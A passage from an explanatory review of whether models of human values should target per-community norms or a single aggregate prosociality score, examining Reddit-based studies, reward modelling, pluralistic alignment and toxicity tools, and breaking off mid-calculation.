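# Community Norms versus Aggregate Prosociality as Targets for Learned Models of What People Value

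## What can a model of human values be trained to match?

Many AI systems rely on a model that predicts what people value. Developers fit the model to human judgments, such as ratings or votes, and then use it to score an assistant's draft answers during training, order the posts in a feed, or point moderators to comments that deserve more attention. Somebody has to choose the model's target by deciding whose approval it should predict. One candidate is an aggregate target, a single standard of good behaviour for all groups together. Another is a community target, a separate standard for each community, which the model learns from what that community rewards or accepts. Researchers have compared the two mainly on Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic-based communities (subreddits) with their own rules and volunteer moderators, because members there leave a public record of votes.

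The same reply can be welcome in one community and deleted in another. One example is a joke answer to the question of why medieval soldiers did not all wear plate armour: "Most of them hadn't reached 40 Defence." It refers to Old School RuneScape, an online role-playing game in which characters need level 40 in the Defence skill to wear some of the better armour. The reply would probably do well in r/2007scape, the game's subreddit. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, describes that community as thriving on humour and its own jargon. In r/AskHistorians, a moderator would delete the reply. Answers there must be in-depth, rest on legitimate sources and give full context, according to the American Historical Association, and the rules ban jokes, personal anecdotes and moralizing.

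If a single model scores this reply, a high score will be wrong for the historians, a low score will be wrong for the players, and a score in the middle will be wrong for both.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to teach a model such numbers starts with pairs. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response. A reward model then assigns each response a score *r*, and a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks A over B:

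$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for turning a language model into an assistant, developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

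In an invented example, the joke is paired with a sourced paragraph on what armour cost, and 95 of 100 r/AskHistorians members pick the paragraph while 80 of 100 r/2007scape members pick the joke. A model trained only on the historians' choices scores the paragraph 2.9 points above the joke, and one trained only on the players' choices scores the joke 1.4 points above the paragraph. If a model sees only the text and learns from both groups, the paragraph leads by 0.3, which is close to a coin toss and describes neither group. The formula does not require this result, because the same model can learn both preferences if the prompt names the community.

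Standard practice leans toward the aggregate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF implicitly fits the average preference and so treats variation among people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how organizations make decisions, adds that developers often run RLHF on aggregated preferences, which may build in a consensus where institutions differ.

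Community members' votes can take the place of paid raters. They are an acceptance signal, a sign of approval that members give without being asked. The task in VASTU is to predict whether a community would approve of a comment, given the community's name, the comment and sometimes the comment it replies to. Goyal and colleagues point out that a model that does this well can serve as a reward model, either ranking candidate responses by predicted local approval or producing preference pairs for training other models. They also suggest using it in feeds and for "positive moderation", where moderators look for contributions to show newcomers as good examples as well as for ones to delete.

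### Preferences, norms and values

A preference is one person's ranking of particular options on a particular occasion, such as a choice between two responses. Norms and values belong to groups. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines social norms as the informal, mostly unwritten rules about acceptable behaviour in a community, and values as the deeper ideals that guide which norms the community makes and enforces. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) also treats values as the basis for norms. In r/AskHistorians, for example, accuracy is a value, and "do not answer with a joke" is a norm that supports it.

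The moderators of r/AskHistorians have also written that norm down, but a model builder can't count on every community to do so. *The Language of Approval* (2025) examined the rules of r/unpopularopinion and r/pcmasterrace. Most of the rules are prohibitions, and none describes how to make a contribution the community would welcome. A model trained only on these rules would learn what moderators remove and very little about what members upvote.

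In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a reason not to treat the sum of everybody's preferences as a norm. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations), and that enough others expect them to follow it, with or without the threat of a sanction (normative expectations). Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm on this account, because people do it regardless of what their neighbours do.

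Since the preference is conditional, one person can hold opposite preferences in two places without being inconsistent. A history student who plays the game may post the armour joke in r/2007scape and be annoyed to find it in r/AskHistorians. Bicchieri defines norms relative to a population, so a rule can be a norm for one population and not for another.

It also allows for norms that most of their followers dislike. In her example, many women in a community would rather not wear a veil, but each may take the others' compliance for religious conviction, so they all comply. A model trained on the preferences the women state in private will miss the norm, and one trained on their behaviour will miss that many of them dislike it.

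Behaviour is also ambiguous because what most people do (the descriptive norm) can differ from what most people approve or disapprove of (the injunctive norm). *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) showed this in a hospital parking garage, where the researchers tucked handbills under the windscreen wipers of 139 visitors and counted how many dropped them on the ground. People widely disapprove of littering, yet 41% littered when the researchers had scattered rubbish on the floor beforehand, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. Drawing attention to the floor widened the gap. Among visitors who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, 54% littered on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one. When the stranger merely walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%.

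The main effect looks solid. The evidence is weaker for the more surprising suggestion that seeing one person litter in a clean place makes people less likely to litter, because the drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to litter.

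The data a model can learn from has the same split between descriptive and injunctive norms. Sorensen and colleagues note that a language model trained on a subreddit's comments learns the distribution of what people write there. That distribution is close to a descriptive norm, while votes are closer to an injunctive one. If most replies in a gaming thread are tired jokes and members upvote only the few fresh ones, a model trained on the comments would learn to produce mostly tired jokes, while one trained on the votes would learn to favor fresh ones.

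### Prosocial behaviour as a common standard

Goyal and colleagues observe in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* that automatic measures of good behaviour online have mostly measured prosocial behaviour. In psychology, the term usually means voluntary actions intended to help or benefit others, as *Prosocial Involvement as a Positive Youth Development Construct* defines it. To produce a prosociality score for text, a model rates each comment for signs of this behaviour, such as politeness or gratitude, using the same rule in every community.

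Psychologists don't agree on how to define prosociality. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed 273 articles on these subjects in four psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. Some psychologists define prosociality by intention, so praying in private for a sick friend counts. Others define it by consequences, which probably excludes the prayer but includes flattering one's boss, as long as the boss enjoys it. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, defend the definition based on intention, partly because "benefit" is hard to measure and partly because a test of outcomes excludes sincere help that fails.

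Pfattheicher and colleagues also discuss a definition from the psychologist John Dovidio (1984), under which behaviour is prosocial exactly when the person's society values it. This definition matters more for the choice of target because, if the society is a subreddit, the two targets become the same. The armour joke is then, by definition, prosocial in r/2007scape but not in r/AskHistorians. Pfattheicher and colleagues note the drawback that militant acts that harm another group can count as prosocial if one's own society values them. Under the intention-based definition, whether communities reward prosocial behaviour is an open question that data can answer.

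That definition is awkward to apply to text, though. Pfattheicher and colleagues want measures to match definitions, so a measure of intended help ought to measure intentions, but a model has only the words. The armour joke reads the same whether its writer meant to cheer somebody up or just to show off.

### What to do with disagreement, and whose judgments count

An aggregate target gives a comment *x* one score, *s(x)*, and a community target gives it a score for each community *c*, *s(x, c)*. A user-level target would give it a score for each user *u*, *s(x, u)*. User-level scores would suit a reader who wants a feed to their own taste. They would be less useful to a moderator, who has to decide what stays up for everybody, and they would miss norms in Bicchieri's sense, which depend on what people expect of one another. Moving from all users to a community, and then to a single user,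 also leaves fewer judgments from which to learn each score.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, distinguishes two choices that arguments about these targets tend to conflate. A developer has to choose what the model should do when people disagree and whose judgments decide whether it has succeeded. For the first choice, the survey adopts three options from Sorensen and colleagues.

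Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. If someone asked about the armour joke, an assistant of this kind would explain that players may enjoy it and that r/AskHistorians does not allow it. A reward model that outputs a single number cannot express that. The assistant may also present a false balance if the developer misjudges which views are reasonable.

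Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that somebody specifies. For example, the model should give the joke a low score if told it is in r/AskHistorians and a high score if told it is in r/2007scape. A community target fits most naturally under this kind of pluralism, and *Whose Alignment?* places differences between organizations here too. Someone must still decide which perspectives a model may follow (Sorensen and colleagues mention hate speech as one to rule out), and a broad label can reduce the people it covers to a stereotype.

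Distributional pluralism means matching frequencies. If 70% of a population would give some answer, the model should give it 70% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where *M* is the model, *H* the humans, *x* the question, *y* an answer and *g* the group in question. The developer needs a definite population before this means anything, and a faithful copy of its opinions includes the harmful ones in proportion to their popularity.

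With steering, it is easy to mistake movement for success. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest measuring how far the model's answers lie from the group's real answers before and after it receives the group's label:

$$\text{gain} = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

Each *d* is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. A positive gain means that the label brought the two closer. Suppose the label "r/2007scape" makes a model raise its score for every joke, including the stale ones that players downvote. The model has responded to the label, but its gain may still be negative.

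Whose judgments count is a separate question. A model could match the share of all Reddit users who like the armour joke, or the share of r/AskHistorians members who do. Both would be distributional pluralism, but the two shares could differ widely. Wu and Bodhwani sort the possible judges into aggregate populations, countries and regions, and subgroups. Only 29 of the 70 works they surveyed met their conditions for inclusion in the resulting grid. Those conditions include naming both an objective and an actual group of people to check it against. Online communities fit the grid poorly. Shared practices or self-selection may hold a community together, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating it as another demographic subgroup.

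They also treat individual users separately, arguing that predicting one person's taste does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead classifies personalization as steerable pluralism. The difference is mostly one of classification, since a single user is both a perspective that a model can follow and a very small panel of judges.

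*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) approaches the question of judges through governance, arguing that whether a system is aligned depends on for whom, to what degree and by what standard. "For r/AskHistorians" is an incomplete answer because moderators there enforce the rules, but readers who have never seen the rules can vote. The armour joke might collect upvotes in the minutes before a moderator deletes it. A prosociality score also has judges, though they are harder to spot, including the researchers who decided, guided by social psychology, which features of a comment to count.

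## How is prosocial behaviour measured with a single score?

A platform that wants to sort comments by how prosocial they are needs a single score that covers behaviours as different as thanking a stranger and answering a beginner's question. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) built one for Reddit in *Conversations Gone Alright*. They listed kinds of behaviour that social psychologists count as prosocial, wrote a rule for measuring each, checked the measurements against human judgment and merged them into one score. Goyal and colleagues later tested this score against upvotes.

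The score describes a whole conversation, which consists of all the replies beneath a comment that directly answers the original post. This approach treats an opening comment as good if a good conversation follows it. Bao and colleagues quote a definition of prosocial behaviour based on intentions, but many of their measures are of outcomes, such as how many people reply.

### Eight kinds of behaviour

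The eight kinds are information sharing, gratitude, esteem enhancement (making people think better of themselves), social support, social cohesion, donating, mentoring and the absence of antisocial behaviour. Some of the rules for detecting them are very simple. A reply counts as expressing gratitude if it contains an item from a fixed list, such as "thank you" or "bless your soul". Any spelling of "haha", "hehe" or "lol" counts as laughter. "You are" or "your [something] is" counts as a compliment when followed immediately by strongly positive words.

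Other metrics need a trained model. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize advice by telling comments in subreddits with "Advice" in their names, such as r/legaladvice, from comments elsewhere. For politeness and supportiveness, they trained language models on text that people had rated. They took toxicity scores from Perspective API, a free Google service that scores short texts between 0 and 1.

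They started from about 500 million comments posted on Reddit in 2017, which formed 140.5 million conversations in some 66,000 subreddits. They kept 26 million conversations for training and testing. They left out every conversation whose opening comment a moderator had removed, so the data would not include the armour joke from r/AskHistorians or any other comment that a community's moderators had rejected so plainly.

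In r/2007scape the joke would stay up. It contains no thanks, link or compliment, so its score would depend on how many people replied, how many of them typed "lol" and how many upvotes those replies received.

### Which metrics matched people's judgments

To check the metrics, two annotators completed three rounds of training and then judged which conversation in each of 2,388 pairs contained more prosocial behaviour. On 300 pairs that both judged, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but agreement between two people who trained together is little evidence of how Reddit's users would judge.

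Bao and colleagues then compared each metric with the annotators' choices, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. If the metric and the annotators each favour the first conversation in half of the pairs, the correlation equals twice their rate of agreement, minus one. A correlation of 0.62 then means that they agree on 81% of pairs, and 0.03 means about 52%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

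| Kind of behaviour | Metrics and their correlation with the annotators' choices |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | Informative replies 0.35; links 0.51; links to educational sites 0.62 |
| Gratitude | Expressions of thanks 0.32 |
| Esteem enhancement | Average politeness 0.03*; compliments 0.54; total net score of the replies 0.55 |
| Social support | Average supportiveness 0.05* |
| Social cohesion | Number of replies 0.60; direct replies to the opening comment 0.15; depth of the thread 0.54; pairs of people in sustained conversation 0.55; longest two-person exchange 0.62; laughter 0.27; personal disclosure 0.41; echoing the opening comment's small words, such as "the" and "of" 0.10† |
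| Donating | Links to charities and fundraisers 0.30* |
| Mentoring | Replies that give advice 0.40 |
| Absence of antisocial behaviour | Share of replies that are not toxic 0.34; share that are not extremely toxic 0.12*; toxic replies −0.29; extremely toxic replies −0.10* |

\* Not statistically significant. † Average over several types of word, of which ten were significant.

The number of replies alone reaches 0.60, close to the best figure in the table. This is partly because annotators were asked which conversation contained more prosocial behaviour, and a longer conversation has room for more. Length is also an imperfect sign of cohesion. A twenty-turn quarrel between two people counts as a sustained exchange just as a friendly chat does, although toxic replies, low politeness or downvotes can lower its overall score.

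Surprisingly, politeness and supportiveness had no significant association with the annotators' choices. Thread length may help to explain this, because both measures are averages over the replies and don't grow with the thread as the counts do. Bao and colleagues' supportiveness model correlated at only 0.58 with human ratings, and they suggest that better models of the two qualities might change the result. They want further work to confirm the finding.

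The figure of 0.62 for educational links also needs some caution, because it is probably based on not many more than 100 pairs. Such links appear in 0.7% of conversations, and Bao and colleagues had to add 388 pairs to the original 2,000 so that every metric except donations would occur in at least 100 pairs.

One of Bao and colleagues' metrics is the replies' total net score (upvotes minus downvotes), which they treat as a sign of esteem. It correlates at 0.55 with the annotators' choices. Votes also helped train the classifier for informative replies, whose positive examples were answers with a score above 2. The aggregate target therefore includes some local approval, so if players upvote the banter under the armour joke, the conversation's prosociality score goes up. Anyone testing whether communities upvote prosocial comments has to remove the votes from the score first, because otherwise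 the test is partly circular.

### Merging the metrics into one number

Bao and colleagues combined the metrics using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarize measurements that rise and fall together. The table below shows PCA applied to four invented conversations and two metrics.

| Conversation | Thanks | Links | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
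| A | 5 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

Both metrics average 3. On a graph with thanks on one axis and links on the other, the four conversations lie close to a diagonal line. The first component is a conversation's position along the direction in which the conversations differ most, which here is that diagonal:

$$\text{first component} = \frac{(\text{thanks} - 3) + (\text{links} - 3)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

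The second component is the position at right angles to the first, and depends on the difference between thanks and links. Each metric has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of 2.5, so the total is 5. The first component's variance is 4.5, so keeping only that component preserves 90% of the variation with half the numbers. However, A and B then have the same score, although people in A gave more thanks and people in B shared more links.

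This calculation uses no human judgment. The same numbers would produce the same first component even if the columns counted insults and links, which would not make it a measure of prosociality. If the first component explains a large share of the variance, the metrics vary together, but a separate check is needed to tell whether they measure prosocial behaviour as a group.

In the real data, the first component accounts for 57.4% of the variance and the second for about 10%. The first correlates at 0.63 with the annotators' choices, so Bao and colleagues adopted it as their single score. That correlation is only about 0.01 higher than the best individual metric's and 0.03 higher than that of a simple count of replies.

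The score seems to measure more than the length of a conversation. Bao and colleagues report that it gives negative weight to the antisocial metrics, whereas a measure of length alone would tend to rise with the number of toxic replies, since longer threads have more replies of every kind. But the second component mostly picks out conversations with many upvotes and few replies, which suggests that the first component, the score itself, depends heavily on how much people talk.

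### Forecasting a good conversation

A platform has to rank new comments before anyone replies to them. Bao and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a conversation's eventual score from the post, the opening comment, the time and the subreddit's name. The best model explained 27% of the variation in scores. Their own language model's error was lowest in subreddits such as r/aww and r/funny, and highest in argumentative ones such as r/changemyview and r/geopolitics.

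The model takes the subreddit's name as input, but its target is still aggregate. It can learn that a joke tends to start longer threads in one subreddit than in another, though the same rule defines a good thread in all of them.

In a second test, the model had to pick which of two opening comments on the same post would lead to the more prosocial conversation. It was right 57.8% of the time, and people were right 56.3% of the time. Bao and colleagues call this a 24% improvement over people relative to chance, because 7.8 points above 50% is 24% more than 6.3 points. But the test set held roughly 340 pairs, so the gap is about five pairs and could easily be luck.

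Picking the conversation with the higher final score would have been right 86.5% of the time. Most of the model's errors therefore come from the difficulty of predicting the final score rather than from the score itself. The 86.5% is somewhat inflated because in about 30% of the pairs one of the opening comments had received no replies, which makes the choice easy for a score built largely from counts.

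### Why use one score for everybody?

Apart from any moral case for a shared standard, the arguments for a single score are mostly practical. Once built, the score needs no training data from the community where a platform applies it, so the platform can score even a new subreddit immediately. It takes little computation, and because the same rule applies everywhere, researchers can compare communities or follow one over several years.

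The score also measures prosocial behaviour that toxicity scores miss. An empty forum has no toxicity, but few people would call it a success. Annotators gave less weight to the share of non-toxic replies than to sustained conversation or useful links. Bao and colleagues conclude that the absence of abuse is not enough to show that a platform is healthy.

Perspective API shows how attractive a free, shared score can be. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the tool. It returned a score in about 100 milliseconds and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers kept using it partly because others had, which made their results comparable.

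The prosociality score is less reliable for comparing communities than it appears. Both conversations in each of the original 2,000 pairs came from the same post, so annotators never compared a conversation in r/AskHistorians with one in r/2007scape. Their judgments support using the score to rank replies under a post, but they don't show that a subreddit with a higher average is kinder or more helpful, since its members may just talk more.

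Bao and colleagues call their model "agnostic to the community" and note that members of sports and gaming communities where people joke around may find politeness out of place. They suggest building the norms of specific communities into later models.

Hartmann and colleagues make the same criticism of Perspective, which gives a sentence the same score regardless of who says it, to whom, and under what norms. It often flags slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Applying one rule to all text also did not ensure equal treatment, since Perspective has given an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

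The rule also changed over time, because Google retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Scores from different years may therefore come from different versions of the model.

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will shut the service down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as AI has improved. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to recompute the toxicity part of Bao and colleagues' score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still check new tools against the old one.

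### Later scores, and scores from language models

General measures of good comments were in use before 2021. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (2020), for example, introduced 12,000 annotated news comments and defined a constructive comment as a high-quality contribution to the conversation. Jigsaw later added "bridging attributes" to Perspective, which score a comment for qualities that may help people talk across divides. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a dataset of human ratings for these attributes. It defines reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion, drawing on Bao and colleagues for compassion. These scores apply only to a comment's own words, so starting a long thread does not raise its score.

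Some evidence suggests that ranking comments by such scores changes how readers see a discussion. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), who all worked at Jigsaw, tested this with 460 American news readers in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*. Moving constructive and curious comments up the page made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

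*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports the largest field test so far. A browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One group saw posts and comments ranked by their average bridging score, and another saw them ranked by that average minus penalties for toxic and outraged language. Each formula was the same on all three platforms and in every subreddit.

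The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across the five ranking methods, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 points in the gap between the parties on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare that drop with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The bridging score alone had no statistically significant effect. The version with penalties reduced polarization by a statistically significant 0.042 standard deviations, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. The experiment therefore supports a score that combines good and bad qualities better than it supports a purely positive one. It also measured the effect on users' politics rather than whether a subreddit's members thought the top comments were good.

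Two of the other methods used OpenAI's language models as raters. In one, GPT-4o-mini estimated how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, and the lower estimate became the post's score. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate this rater. In the other, GPT-4o helped select political posts to add to people's feeds, and the selection excluded posts that were too niche. On Reddit it also excluded satire, because a reader often needs to know the community to understand it. These filters make sense for a general audience, but the armour joke would probably fail both, which would be an unfair way to judge a joke meant for RuneScape players.

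Language models have made it much easier to change what a score measures, because a researcher can write a definition in a prompt instead of training a new classifier. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, for instance, used a language model after other methods gave modest results. The 2026 study could then apply its own definitions without translating them into Perspective's categories, but the commercial model gave no measure of confidence in its labels.

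People can interpret the wording of a prompt differently. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate empathy in r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two graduate students who rated 40 comments using the same instructions agreed only moderately (0.56 for warmth towards the poster and 0.46 for understanding, where 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mainly over comments that showed empathy for somebody else in the story. A better model would not fix this, because somebody still has to decide whether empathy for people other than the poster counts.

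Models can predict the average opinion well. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled posts for the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and benevolence. Its typical error against the annotators' consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for individual annotators. This result is encouraging for an aggregate target, but it is weaker evidence about groups whose views differ from the consensus, because a model could score well on this test while getting such a group wrong every time.

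Other researchers use many scores instead of one. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness. The scores follow a common rule, but each user decides how much each quality matters.

Researchers now apply the same kinds of measure to chatbots. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that answers with more reasoning and nuance were more likely to get a user's highest rating, so a reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to favour such answers. A high prosociality score may also have drawbacks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found more prosocial language in text chats than in voice chats, and suggests that so much supportive language could make some users more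 reliant on the chatbot.

Hartmann and colleagues see a similar trade-off in newer moderation models that take their definition of harm from a prompt. These models can account for context that Perspective did not, but whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and few people keep careful records of how their prompts change. A moderator of r/AskHistorians could write a prompt that rewards sources and penalizes jokes, using the same software that produces a general score to target the community's own norms.

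## Do online communities reward what the prosociality score measures?

If every community upvoted the comments that a prosociality score rates highly, models trained on an aggregate target and a community target would give similar answers, and the choice between them would matter little. Goyal and colleagues tested whether communities do this in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, using comments from 80 popular subreddits, including r/2007scape and r/AskHistorians. They concluded that prosociality explains little of what communities reward. Their headline figure, that existing measures miss 82% of community values, is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. A separate comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring comments supports a more modest version of the claim.

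### Naming what members upvoted

The comments come from two periods, May 2016 to February 2017 (called 2016 below) and all of 2022. A comment counted as highly upvoted if its net score was in the top 5% for its subreddit. Goyal and colleagues sampled 100 such comments from every subreddit for each period, 16,000 in all, and paired each with the comment it replied to. They left out comments that moderators had removed and comments by moderators or known bots.

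The researchers then gave GPT-4o each pair with a description of the subreddit, told it that the comment had received many upvotes, and asked for one to three keywords that might explain why. GPT-4o could answer "N/A" if the comment seemed to deserve downvotes instead. This produced 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022, many of them near-synonyms. The researchers grouped each set into 100 clusters by similarity of meaning, had GPT-4o name the clusters, and regrouped them by hand where necessary. This left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, including "N/A" in both.

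The totals depend on how finely the researchers grouped the keywords, so the rise from 64 to 72 is poor evidence that Reddit users' tastes broadened. The researchers then sorted the values by how many subreddits each one appeared in.

| Level | Share of the 80 subreddits | Values in 2016 | Values in 2022 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | At least 75% | 3 | 2 | Humour, relatability |
| Meso | Between 25% and 75% | 13 | 20 | Prosociality, nostalgia, social commentary |
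| Micro | Less than 25% | 47 | 49 | Resilience, inclusivity, guidance |

Humour appeared in nearly every subreddit. GPT-4o gave that label to 4,064 of the 8,000 comments from 2016 and 2,721 of those from 2022. "Relatable" was about as common. GPT-4o gave it to a comment in r/television that answered a story about a cheating ex with the commenter's own fears about a partner. The third macro value in 2016 was concision, as in a one-line comment in r/2007scape about ignoring people until they disappear.

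At the meso level, GPT-4o found nostalgia in a comment from an r/2007scape member who missed the excitement of playing RuneScape as a child. It found prosociality in 56 subreddits in 2016 and 49 in 2022. One example is an r/changemyview comment that thanked somebody for a new perspective. Resilience, a micro value, appeared in seven subreddits in 2022. An r/UpliftingNews comment showed it by describing a woman who had been in a car crash and decided to help someone who was trapped.

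Two annotators checked the labels on 160 of the 2022 comments, two from each subreddit. On average, they judged that 77% of the labels fitted. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, or 0.73 without "relatable", which is one of the most common values and the one they disagreed on most often. They judged only whether a comment showed a quality, which is easier than judging whether members upvoted it for that quality.

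Goyal and colleagues repeated the extraction with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. It produced the same macro values for 2016 and added concision for 2022. Its lists contain no value that was absent from GPT-4o's. The results therefore don't seem to depend on one company's model.

Some of the labels fit the subreddits' written rules. GPT-4o did not find "guidance" in r/depression or r/Showerthoughts, which have rules against giving advice. It also did not find "personal" in r/legaladvice or r/science, which ban personal anecdotes. But moderators delete comments that break those rules, and the researchers excluded deleted comments, so the pattern may reflect moderators' deletions more than users' votes.

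Other labels are harder to interpret. GPT-4o found humour and concision in upvoted comments from 2016 in all 80 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, whose rules ban jokes and ask for in-depth answers. Perhaps the humour there was a dry aside in a historian's long answer. If so, the label "humour" covers both that aside and the armour joke, although r/AskHistorians would keep the aside and delete the joke.

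### Do prosocial comments get more upvotes?

To answer this, the researchers drew up to 2,500 highly upvoted comments from each subreddit in each period and, for comparison, an equal number with net scores below the 70th percentile. They rated every comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, using language models from Bao and colleagues. They then used PCA to combine the three ratings into one prosociality score, which kept 75% to 82% of their variance, depending on the subreddit.

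Finally, for each subreddit, a logistic regression estimated how a comment's odds of being in the highly upvoted group changed as this score rose. Since the groups were the same size, the odds for a comment picked at random were 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 2 means that adding one point to the score raises those odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance, and an odds ratio of 0.5 means that it lowers them to 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

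Goyal and colleagues report odds ratios below 1 for 76.3% of subreddits in 2016 and 82% in 2022. They describe these as shares of all the subreddits, but the percentages must leave out subreddits without a statistically significant result, as the paper's plot does. They mention 14 subreddits with odds ratios above 1 in 2016 and 9 in 2022. If these are the remaining 23.7% and 18%, the percentages are based on totals of 59 and 50 subreddits.

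| As the prosociality score rises, the odds of high votes... | Subreddits in 2016 | Subreddits in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 14 | 9 |
| Fall | 45 | 41 |
| Show no significant change | 21 | 30 |

Of all 80 subreddits, 56% had a negative relationship in 2016 and 51% in 2022. These shares are well below the published figures, but negative results still outnumber positive ones by more than three to one in 2016 and more than four to one in 2022. Chance can't explain this, because if prosociality made no difference anywhere, about 4 of the 80 subreddits would have significant results, split roughly evenly between the two directions.

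The odds ratio was above 5 in r/aww, r/pokemongo and r/science in 2016 and in r/photoshopbattles in 2022, but no subreddit passed 5 in both periods. Goyal and colleagues take this to mean that more prosocial comments in these subreddits are five times more likely to be highly upvoted, which overstates the effect. Multiplying even odds by five raises the chance from 50% to 83%. The odds ratio is also for a one-point increase in the merged score, which is a very large difference, assuming the regressions used the score without rescaling it. Each of the three ratings runs from 0 to 1, so one point is more than half of the merged score's possible range, and two ordinary comments would rarely be that far apart.

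The negative results also need some caution. These regressions had no other predictors, such as a comment's timing or position in the thread. A reply like "Thanks, that fixed it" tends to come late and deep in a thread, where few people will see it, so it would probably get few upvotes even in a subreddit whose members value being thanked.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because multiplying the component by −1 leaves the variance it explains unchanged. If the researchers fitted the component separately in each subreddit, as the range from 75% to 82% suggests, they needed to make sure that a high score meant "more prosocial" in every subreddit. They don't describe doing so. In any subreddit where the component was reversed, a positive relationship would appear negative.

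Other evidence doesn't share this weakness. For VASTU, Goyal and colleagues entered the same three ratings into a prediction model without merging them, using comments from the 2016 period. In advice subreddits, prosocial language pushed the model's predictions towards approval more strongly than any other group of features. In gaming, science and politics, it pushed them slightly away from approval. The science group includes r/science, which had one of the highest odds ratios in the regressions, so the two analyses partly disagree. Park and colleagues, a different team, had a language model rewrite comments to change one trait at a time and predicted how each community would vote on the result. They found a much stronger preference for very supportive comments in r/askscience than in its spin-off, r/shittyaskscience.

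### Where the 82% comes from

The headline figure comes from a different test, which uses only the 16,000 highly upvoted comments. Goyal and colleagues called a comment's prosociality "high" if its score was more than one standard deviation above the mean. For each value, they calculated the share of comments labeled with it that had high prosociality, and called this the recall of the prosociality measures.

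Recall reached 25% for only 14 of the 64 values in 2016 and 10 of the 72 in 2022. The measures therefore fell short on 78% of values in the first period and 86% in the second. The average is 82%, which is how Goyal and colleagues arrive at the statement in their abstract that existing models were "inadequate to capture on average 82% of the values". (The 82% in the 2022 regressions is a coincidence.)

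A recall of 25% sounds like failure, since it means missing three comments out of four. But the threshold allows only a small share of comments to count as high in the first place. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that share is

$$P(Z > 1) \approx 0.16,$$

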